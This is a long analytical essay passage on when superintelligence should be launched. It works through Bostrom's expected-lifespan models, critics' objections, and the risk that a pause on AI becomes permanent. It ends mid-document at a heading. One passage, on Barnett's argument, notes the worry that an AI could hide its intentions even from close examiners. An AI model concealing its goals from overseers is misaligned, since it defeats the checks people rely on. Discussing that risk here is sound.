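The simplest version of the calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Someone with a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year can expect to live another 40 years, and in general a yearly chance of m gives 1/m years. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m1 the chance after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, the expected amounts of good life are:

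- Never launching: q0/m0
- Launching now: (1 − x) × q1/m1

Launching is better whenever x is less than 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Bostrom estimates that people have 40 years left on average, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would still die in accidents, but they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If those years are no better than present ones, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 1,400, it is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives the limits for a better quality of life:

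| Years left after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The arithmetic does support a limit as high as 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than the 40 people would otherwise have left. The limit stays high even if the medicine is unlikely to work. If a successful superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of delivering 1,400-year lives and otherwise changes nothing, people can expect an average of 176 years after a success, and the limit is 77 percent.

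The limit on acceptable risk is more sensitive to what failure looks like. The formula assumes that failure kills everyone. Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might spare many people, which would raise the limit further, perhaps to 100 percent. But some failures could be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the AI permanently enslaved everyone else. If every failure brought 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success are good, the limit would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

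### How long to wait for a safer launch

Nobody really has to choose between now and never, because people could also wait until AI is safer. A patient can put off an operation in the hope of a better surgeon, at the risk of dying in the meantime. Bostrom models this by letting the risk start at p0 and fall at a rate r as safety research advances. If the launch comes after t years, the expected number of years left to a person alive today is:

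E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best moment comes when one more year of waiting would do exactly as much harm as good. Setting the derivative of E to zero shows that this happens when the risk has fallen to:

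(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a continuous 10 percent a year, with m0 at 0.025 and m1 at 0.0007, people should launch when it reaches 19.4 percent, after about nine and a half years. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But each person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch with an 81 percent chance of success, a loss of about 2.0 points. The value of an extra year of ordinary life before the launch makes up the small difference.

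Launching immediately would give people 700 years each on average. Waiting gives them about 900, even though about a fifth of those now alive die before the launch. So anyone who believes those two inputs, and accepts everything else in the model, should support a delay of nearly a decade. That is hardly what most people mean by accelerating AI. (On the impersonal view the same case calls for a much longer wait, because ordinary deaths don't end humanity's future.)

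The best launch date depends mainly on how fast the risk falls compared with how fast people die. The number of years gained from a success makes almost no difference, just as the number of future lives made no difference in the 2003 argument. If a success would bring 14,000 years of life instead of 1,400, people should launch only about three months sooner.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waits for many combinations. (In these figures the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, which is very slightly faster than the continuous rate.)

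| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow and fast progress in reducing risk both favour an early launch. When research hardly lowers the risk, people gain little by waiting, and when it lowers the risk quickly, they don't have to wait long. Waiting longest makes sense when the initial risk is high and research lowers it at a moderate pace.

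### Old and young would choose different dates

The model exaggerates how many people will die in the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the people alive. The model's constant death rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The figures differ because real death rates stay low for most of life and climb steeply in old age. At the real current rate, people in the worked example should wait about 20 years, until the risk falls to about 6.5 percent. The best wait is somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but it is still much longer than nine and a half years.

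People with different death rates also have conflicting interests, which can't be seen in an average. In the same example, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should want a launch within a month, accepting a risk of almost 50 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so would lose almost nothing by waiting a decade or two, unless life after the launch would also be much better.

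Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social welfare recommend, the best date for society also becomes earlier. He reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

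One objection is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. If so, the old would gain less from superintelligence, the young would have more to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor conditions. It can't show whether a thousandth year would be worth as much as a fiftieth, because no one has lived that long.

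### Impatience and fear of losing what one has

Discounting the future usually favours delay here, because most of the 1,400 years lie centuries ahead, while death from a failed launch would come soon. In the arguments about general progress, discounting favoured speed.

A discount rate has the same effect in the formulas as an extra yearly chance of dying. At an ordinary rate of 3 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never falls from about 97 percent to 1 − (0.0007 + 0.03)/(0.025 + 0.03), which is 44 percent.

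If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatience can instead favor launching earlier, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. But this effect is limited. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34 percent, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because waiting delays that life but makes them more likely to get it.

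People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom represents this by raising the (discounted) number of good years to the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics research. Doubling that number then makes a life only about 1.7 times as valuable. The table adds these changes one at a time. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the limits follow from its formulas.

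| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, and later life is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years count for less and less | 61% | 8.4 years |

The waits change much less than the limits do. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically alter the picture. This is true of the amounts he tries, but they may be too small. Leaving discounting aside, a person with his typical value would accept a coin toss between immediate death and 2.6 times their remaining lifespan. With the most cautious of his three values, they would accept it for 2.9 times. Bostrom says that few people would accept the toss for twice their remaining lifespan, and most of those who would refuse it would probably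 still refuse at three times.

### Move fast, then pause

In the models so far, people could launch superintelligence today, and safety research advances at a steady pace. Neither assumption is realistic, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until human-level AI exists, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and full deployment.

He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of phase 2, when researchers could study the real system, test it under controlled conditions, and use it to help with their work. Progress would then slow as the easier problems ran out. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

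The table shows the best length of pause once human-level AI exists, for the scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that use the slower rate of 5 percent. These include the 3 percent discount rate, a doubled quality of life and risk aversion.

| Risk if launched today | Human-level AI exists now | 5 years away | 10 years away | 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | No pause |
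| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The pause lengths that recur in Bostrom's results, 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, are exactly the points at which he assumes safety research slows down. The model supports ending a pause when progress drops off, but the estimate that this will take about a year comes mostly from his guess about the rates of progress. If the easy problems took five years to solve instead of one, the best pause would often last about five years.

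Launching can be the best choice even when much of the danger remains. In a scenario where human-level AI exists now and has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, 1.3 years of work would lower that chance to about 26 percent, and the best choice would then be to launch.

When people can also shorten phase 1, they often should, because they then reach the productive part of the research sooner. If human-level AI is five years away and the risk today is 50 percent, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

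Hurrying to build human-level AI is much easier than pausing once it is built. Companies already have strong reasons to hurry, but a company can pause for over a year only if it is far ahead or its rivals agree to stop too. Bostrom puts the present lead at a few months. Hurrying without the pause also increases the risk. In the example, a developer who built human-level AI at once and then couldn't pause would launch at a risk of 50 percent, compared with 39 percent if the technology had arrived on schedule.

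### What safety tests would add

A fixed date is a poor plan when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom therefore also models a decision-maker who begins phase 2 thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. A system with a 40 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 40 percent of the time.

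These tests are crude but useful. The seven risks average 50 percent, and safety work has lowered that average to 40 percent by the first test. Because safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The decision-maker can then launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures.

Testing doesn't always make the launch later or safer. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where human-level AI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 percent to 17.3. In another, where human-level AI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4 percent to 16.9. People benefit in both cases because they stop delaying systems that are probably safe.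 But Bostrom says these results depend on whether the people in charge will delay the launch when a test goes badly.

### Why a real pause could go wrong

No one can directly set the date when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while training stopped, so AI would leap ahead suddenly when the pause ended. The institutions that enforced the pause could also become oppressive.

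A short pause could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that leaders could keep putting off a launch, just as someone who means to go swimming but dreads the cold water may think "not today" every day.

The danger of a pause depends on who carries it out. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban could prevent some cheating and secret work if inspectors enforced it well, but it would be the most likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere. He also sees some scope for a limited deal in which the United States and China both stop large training runs for a fixed time.

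These possibilities are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom assigns them no probabilities, so they can't show that pausing is worse on balance than racing. Some also count against pausing late, because governments are likely to be most tempted to cheat or run secret projects when human-level AI already exists and everyone can see what it is worth.

### Other ways to live longer

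Biologists might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of much less dangerous AI systems. Some readers object that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but gives no probability for this possibility.

The objection has some force, because the 97 percent limit is based on the assumption that people would have only 40 years left without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine had a 20 percent chance of extending that to 1,400 years, they could expect about 312 more years without superintelligence, and the limit would fall to 78 percent.

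Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Fewer people would die over those 50 years than in ten years at present rates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also models a fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as human-level AI exists. This has a smaller effect, partly because people still discount the future. If the technology exists today and the risk is 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, the best pause is 14.9 years.

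Bostrom doubts that the death rate will fall quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Human-level AI that isn't yet fully deployed might even raise the death rate, by helping people make biological weapons or by setting off a war. If the death rate doubles during the pause, the best length for the pause is shorter in some scenarios and unchanged in others.

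Clinical trials would presumably also delay treatments that a superintelligence invented, but the model assumes that the death rate drops on the day of the launch. A ten-year lag makes little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching, since it lowers the limit from 97 percent to 96. More importantly, money spent on ageing research saves lives directly and reduces the harm of waiting for safer AI.

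### People want more than extra years

The surgery comparison leaves out most of what people care about, because the model assumes that everyone wants as many good years as possible for themselves. A patient may refuse a risky operation because they want to see a daughter married or don't want to gamble, and doctors normally respect that.

Bostrom discusses one exception, which is that people care about their relatives. A grandmother might want to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who have plenty of time, but they might want to hurry for her sake. He expects the two wishes to roughly cancel out.

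That answer covers only relatives who are alive today. Many people also want humanity to continue after they are gone, and no opposing wish offsets this. Suppose someone cares about humanity's survival as much as about their own 1,400 years, and nothing except AI threatens it. Then the highest risk they should accept in choosing to launch AI now over never launching it falls from 97 percent to 49 percent. In the worked example, they should wait about 17.5 years instead of 9.5, until the risk is down to about 9 percent. They don't need to hold the impersonal view, because this is a preference of someone who already exists.

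Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct by itself. He treats it as one component of a more plausible mixture of views, or as one bloc in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where each ethical theory holds some seats. He has also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That seems right, but a government that neglects future generations may still care whether any exist.

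If people combine the person-affecting and impersonal views by adding up the values each assigns, the impersonal view will nearly always determine the result because its values are so much larger. If they instead give each view a share of influence over the decision, the interests of people now alive could justify some speedup in AI development, though less than the person-affecting view would justify alone.

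### Häggström's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom has influenced his thinking about AI as much as almost anyone, and that Bostrom's paper shocked him. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should want an early launch more than most people do, but he finds the idea abhorrent.

Häggström objects that the paper counts only people alive today and considers almost nothing but their well-being. He suspects that if ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent, or even 1 percent. A defender of the model could say that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström considers that an especially dangerous kind of paternalism.

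He also points out that launching immediately is sometimes best in the model even at a risk of 95 percent. But in the basic model, this happens only when waiting would never make AI any safer, and with a 3 percent discount rate, never launching is better in that case.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular ethical view. Bostrom does state the limits of his analysis. He puts "Existing People" in the subtitle, says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and warns at the top of the LessWrong version that other important factors would affect which date is best overall.

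Bostrom is less careful elsewhere. He ends with a slogan that reads like policy advice, and he says without any condition that developing superintelligence is like surgery, not Russian roulette. On his website, he writes that "it becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls this only "plausible". The weaker word fits the models better, since a higher discount rate or a bleaker view of failure can reverse the result. People who quote the 97 percent as a reason for the whole world to hurry, without mentioning whose interests it measures, are reading the 2026 paper as selectively as others have read the 2003 one.

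Häggström's best objection concerns consent, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. A heart patient decides about their own operation, but launching superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, including healthy young adults and people who had refused. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Defenders of speed can answer that a moratorium also binds people who never agreed to it, some of whom will die before a cure arrives. Häggström asks for a vote only before the launch, not before a delay, and someone dying of cancer could lose that vote and have no other treatment.

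## The claim that never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe

A world that gave up on advanced AI for good could well enter permanent stagnation, one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. His definition therefore gives some support to wolajacy's claim that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

Some of the fiercest opponents of building superintelligence in the near future agree with much of this. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that never creating minds smarter than ours would be a great tragedy, and deny only that the choice is now or never. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the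 help of genetically engineered geniuses.

However, the definition doesn't mention superintelligence, and human scientists with narrower AI tools might also reach technological maturity, only more slowly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this hope in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), and guesses that giving up the most capable systems would be a bigger sacrifice than its supporters expect. He is probably right if a ban on those systems has to last forever, because governments would then have to hold back computing in general, which much other technology depends on.

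Even if never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe, that is a reason not to pause only if a pause meant to be temporary would become permanent.

### How likely a permanent halt would have to be

Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if development continues, and a pause would cut this to 15 percent. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent. With a pause, a good outcome requires that people eventually lift it and that AI then turns out well. If h is the probability that the pause becomes permanent, the chance of a good outcome is (1 − h) × 85 percent. This is higher than 80 percent as long as h is below 1 − 80/85, or about 6 percent.

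If r is the risk without a pause and s is the risk after one, the pause is worthwhile when h is below (r − s)/(1 − s).

| Risk without a pause | Risk after a pause | Highest acceptable chance that the pause becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 19% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% |

Advocates of caution can't dismiss this problem by citing the 2003 argument about delay. By that argument, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by one in 100 million. But if the wait also has a one-in-a-million chance of never ending, it does far more harm than good.

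In the formula, a permanent halt is exactly as bad as the catastrophe the pause is supposed to prevent. This is nearly right on the impersonal view, because people confined to Earth would use almost none of the cosmic endowment. Someone who thinks a long and ordinary human history on Earth would be half as good as the best possible future can accept a 14 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent in the first example. Someone who expects the halt to come with a worldwide tyranny worse than extinction should accept less than 6 percent.

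A pause that eventually ends can still fail by lasting too long. Carlsmith assumes, for illustration, a 0.1 percent chance each year of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. At that rate, a pause of about 60 years would cancel the whole benefit in the first example, even if AI development then resumed on schedule. He calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now. He thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though maybe not for decades.

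### Lost investment

wolajacy's reason for expecting permanence is mainly financial. If AI improves mostly through scale, two forces drive it: Moore's law, which here means the steady fall in the cost of computing, and growing investment. Investment works faster, but it depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the markets. Once investors lose confidence, wolajacy argues, they will be hard to win back, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", meaning a long period in which funding dries up.

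Investors may well react like that. But AI research went through winters in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and funding returned both times. wolajacy also concedes that Moore's law would continue, which makes a permanent halt unlikely. According to Matthew Barnett in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the price of computing has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945. At that rate, if spending on AI training fell to a hundredth of its peak and stayed there, cheaper chips would make up the difference in about 13 to 20 years. The delay might be longer if chipmakers lost their best customers and slowed down, but it still wouldn't be permanent.

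wolajacy's title makes a weaker claim, that this is the best chance humanity will ever have. That could be true even if other chances come later. It would need a different argument, though, showing why superintelligence built in 2050 would be more dangerous than superintelligence built now.

A pause also doesn't have to mean losing staff and funding. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which a leading company stops research on new capabilities and moves its staff to product work and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). The company would still have products to sell, and it would have trained staff when it resumed the research.

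### Rules that nobody lifts

A stronger argument, from Barnett, is that governments may never find a good moment to lift a ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor. Building a nuclear plant remained legal in the United States, but regulators kept adding requirements, and capacity stayed roughly flat from 1990. Campaigners with other aims, such as protecting jobs, might also take over a pause on AI and keep it going.

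Two features of AI could make this worse. If governments demand proof that a system is safe, developers may never be able to supply it, since the main worry is that an AI could hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps centuries. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, lifting it could also make AI advance sharply almost overnight. The longer the pause lasts, the larger that advance would be and the more frightening it would be to lift the pause.

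The worry that people will demand proof of safety has some basis. In the comments on Barnett's essay, one critic defended strict limits "forever" on any system that isn't "pretty rigorously provably safe". Carlsmith supports slowing AI down, but he warns other supporters against standards like formal proof or near-total consensus. Waiting has downsides too, so the best time to resume development will probably come while AI still poses some risk.

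A few writers do ask for a halt with no end date. *Close the gates* (2023) argues for an "indefinite hard limit" on the computation used to train any single neural network. However, the essay mainly aims to stop people from building superhuman AI in the next few years, and an indefinite limit need not be permanent.

Barnett puts the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. By this he means legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end, "without necessarily lasting forever". He discusses a truly permanent pause separately, and says he doesn't find it particularly plausible. His 10 to 50 percent is therefore not an estimate of h in the formula, and the fact that it exceeds the 6 percent limit doesn't by itself defeat the case for pausing.

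In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a subtler way a pause could become permanent. The people who decide when to resume will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they will have time to wait. By the time their health fails, younger people with the same reason to wait will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless one actor or international body had wide control over timing. He also expects a ban to be harder to lift if it grew out of a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopted it for practical reasons.

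### A world government built for safety

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, fears something similar for religious reasons. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that a modern Antichrist would win power by promising to protect people from catastrophes such as nuclear war and runaway AI, and would then stop science. He returned to the theme in private talks in Nashville in October 2026. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he described AI regulation as a step toward a "one world government" and accused the former president and the pope of taking advantage of AI's unpopularity.

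Thiel draws on Christian prophecy and reaches his argument independently of Bostrom's work on stagnation. Even without the theology, his worry is serious, and it is much like Verdon's about a permanent worldwide tyranny.

The weak step in Thiel's argument is from regulation to world government. National governments already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power without one. Carlsmith thinks AI companies whose mistakes could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants, and a national regulator could require this. He is much more worried about regulation at the international level. No global body has the authority that a national government has at home, and he isn't sure that creating one would be desirable even if it greatly reduced the risk from AI. But countries have other options, including treaties like the one on chemical weapons,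 international inspectors and export controls. Thiel's warning applies most strongly to a worldwide ban with no exceptions.

Barnett gives an economic reason to think that a long ban would need something close to a world government. Countries have tried for years to get rid of tax havens and failed, because being one is so lucrative. A country that broke a ban on AI could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. The technology would also get easier to hide as training came to need less computation. Barnett estimated in 2023 that training a human-level AI might eventually take about as much computation as $1 million bought at the time. Researchers had found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If that continued for ten years, one chip could do work that takes about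 10,000 chips today.

Stopping this would mean policing research ideas as well as chips. Barnett quotes a scenario from Bostrom's own work on dangerous technologies, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that officials monitor for suspicious behaviour. He thinks the damage could outlast the ban, and points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

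These are good reasons to fear an attempt at a permanent ban, but they are also reasons to expect the attempt to fail. If a pause can last only under a global police state, it will become permanent only if countries agree to create that state and it never falls. One commenter on Barnett's essay replied that people and states would almost certainly rather give up the pause. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, so tyranny is not far-fetched. That's true, but none of those governments rules the world. To reach 6 percent, one would need something like a one-in-four chance that the pause produces a global police state and a one-in-four chance that the state lasts forever.

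### Would people start again?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts finds it hard to understand the fear that superintelligence will never be built if it isn't built soon. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to the fear of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as wonderful as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it, and "forever is a long time". She suspects that those who want to act now trust their own generation to make decisions but not later ones. She says she may be missing something.

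This is a good answer to the argument from lost investment. Each new generation of investors, scientists and patients would have the same reasons to want superintelligence, and only one generation has to succeed. The answer is weaker if a government can silence the people who want to restart development. People might also lose interest, since Barnett suggests that after centuries of enforced stasis they could come to see it as natural and good. If they had grown up under censorship, it would be hard to call their choice free. But if they understood what they were giving up and still declined, it is much less obvious that anyone in 2026 should overrule them, though the result would probably count as stagnation under Bostrom's definition.

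Grace also says that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. That follows only if a permanent halt is very unlikely. In the 20-to-15 example, a 6 percent chance of a permanent halt would make the two dangers equal.

Carlsmith's analysis supports Grace's conclusion for a more pessimistic reason. He doubts anyone could keep a halt going for decades. Many groups could try to build AI, and a new government might withdraw from the agreement. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect new algorithms, and as algorithms improve, any chips that escape the controls become more dangerous. A pause is therefore more likely to collapse before researchers have made AI safe than to last forever.

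For that reason, he thinks restraint would require three things at once, rather than one long pause followed by unrestricted development. Regulators would stop dangerous projects ("red-lighting"), researchers would keep making AI safer, and some trusted body would approve the next step once it was safe enough ("green-lighting"). He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability. Such a plan must include a way to lift restrictions from the start, which makes them less likely to become permanent, and he thinks governments would also be more willing to adopt it. But countries might have to share secret algorithms so that the approving body could judge them, and the arrangement could concentrate control over AI in very few hands.

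Some recent proposals contain an explicit condition for restarting. In Irving's version, the company resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. He acknowledges that the evidence on this would be ambiguous, and that companies don't usually act on evidence of that kind. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and seek a deal with China, and to resume slowly only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. (Competition between states raises other questions, but here it helps to limit how long a pause can last.)

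Both conditions end a pause that fails to spread. If every important company and country joined, neither condition would apply, and that is when a permanent halt would be most feasible. A successful agreement would therefore need another way to end, such as an expiry date or a safety standard that developers could realistically meet.

### Technologies that people have halted before

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. His main examples are below, with some later history added.

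| Halt | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Experiments combining DNA from different organisms, 1974 | Scientists resumed them within about two years, under safety rules |
| US funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The government lifted the halt in 2017 |
| Nuclear weapons tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty then banned tests above ground |
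| Human cloning and heritable gene editing, various dates | Many national bans remain, though a scientist in China announced gene-edited babies in 2018 |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | The last reactors closed in 2023 |

Three of the five ended in lasting bans, but none of those bans stopped a technology everywhere, so they are weak evidence that permanence is far more likely than 6 percent. The superpowers went on testing nuclear weapons underground and built thousands more. Other countries kept their reactors when Germany closed its own. Cloning comes closest to a worldwide halt, but hardly anyone stands to gain much money or military power from cloning a person. The rewards for breaking an AI ban could be enormous, so the better comparison is probably nuclear weapons, where the 1958 testing moratorium lasted three years.

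Barnett also chose these cases to illustrate two possibilities, so the proportion that ended in bans can't be used to estimate how likely a ban is. The oldest ban is only a few decades old, while permanent stagnation would have to last as long as humanity does.

That is demanding. A halt with a 10 percent chance of ending in each decade has a 35 percent chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.003 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 6 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, its chance of ending would have to stay below about 3 percent per decade, despite wars, changes of government and cheaper computers.

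However, the chance that a pause ends might change over time. A ban that depends on agreement between rivals probably gets more fragile as the technology spreads, whereas a world government with no rivals and total surveillance might get more secure every year. So h should differ greatly between types of pause. It must be close to zero for a single company that stops until its competitors catch up, so even a small gain in safety could justify that pause. A global prohibition that nobody could break would have to reduce the danger from AI much more to be justified.

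## The claim that AI is needed against other catastrophes

Some people argue for superintelligence as a way to reduce existential risk, because an engineered pandemic or a new kind of weapon could destroy humanity during a pause in AI development. They can accept Bostrom's maxim and the cosmic calculation behind it. They disagree with advocates of caution only about the facts, because they think waiting is more dangerous than it looks.

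Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that forgoing superintelligence is not "a risk-free baseline", because humanity would remain exposed to other existential risks, which he expects to grow as people invent more powerful technologies. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could counter new bioweapons, help governments avoid wars, and advise them on the likely results of their biggest decisions. But he leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

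That analysis has to weigh two risks. Transition risk is the one-off risk of catastrophe when superintelligence is introduced. Background risk is the yearly risk of catastrophe from everything else before then. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the transition risk but prolongs exposure to the background risk.

### Binder's rule for when to stop waiting

In 2021 Binder published what may be the simplest possible model of this trade-off. Humanity faces a background risk of b per year until it launches superintelligence. The launch either kills everyone or makes humanity safe for good, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of ending up safe. If the launch comes after t years, and the transition risk has by then fallen to p, that chance is:

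e^(−bt) × (1 − p)

The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the AI launch goes well. Humanity should keep waiting as long as the chance of a good launch rises each year by a larger percentage than the annual background risk of other catastrophes. Suppose a launch has an 80 percent chance of going well today and would have an 80.8 percent chance next year. That is a relative increase of 1 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if the background risk is below about 1 percent a year.

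If safety research lowers the transition risk at a steady rate r, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

b / (b + r)

If r is 10 percent a year and b is 0.1 percent, humanity should launch when the transition risk reaches 1 percent. If b is 1 percent and r is unchanged, it should launch when the transition risk reaches 9 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

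The model also implies that if background risk never drops below some fixed level, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that humanity has no other way to become safe, and it wouldn't follow if vaccines, treaties or better institutions could make humanity safe instead.

Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own background risk at 1 percent a year, and so launch AI once the transition risk fell to 9 percent, even though humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1 percent. Binder worries that sharing safety techniques could then backfire by making AI just safe enough to tempt such a government to launch it. This seems less worrying than it sounds, because in the model the same government would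 otherwise have waited and launched at 9 percent, so a technique that lowers the risk to 5 percent still helps. Sharing a technique does harm only if something else would have stopped the launch.

### One case on the impersonal view

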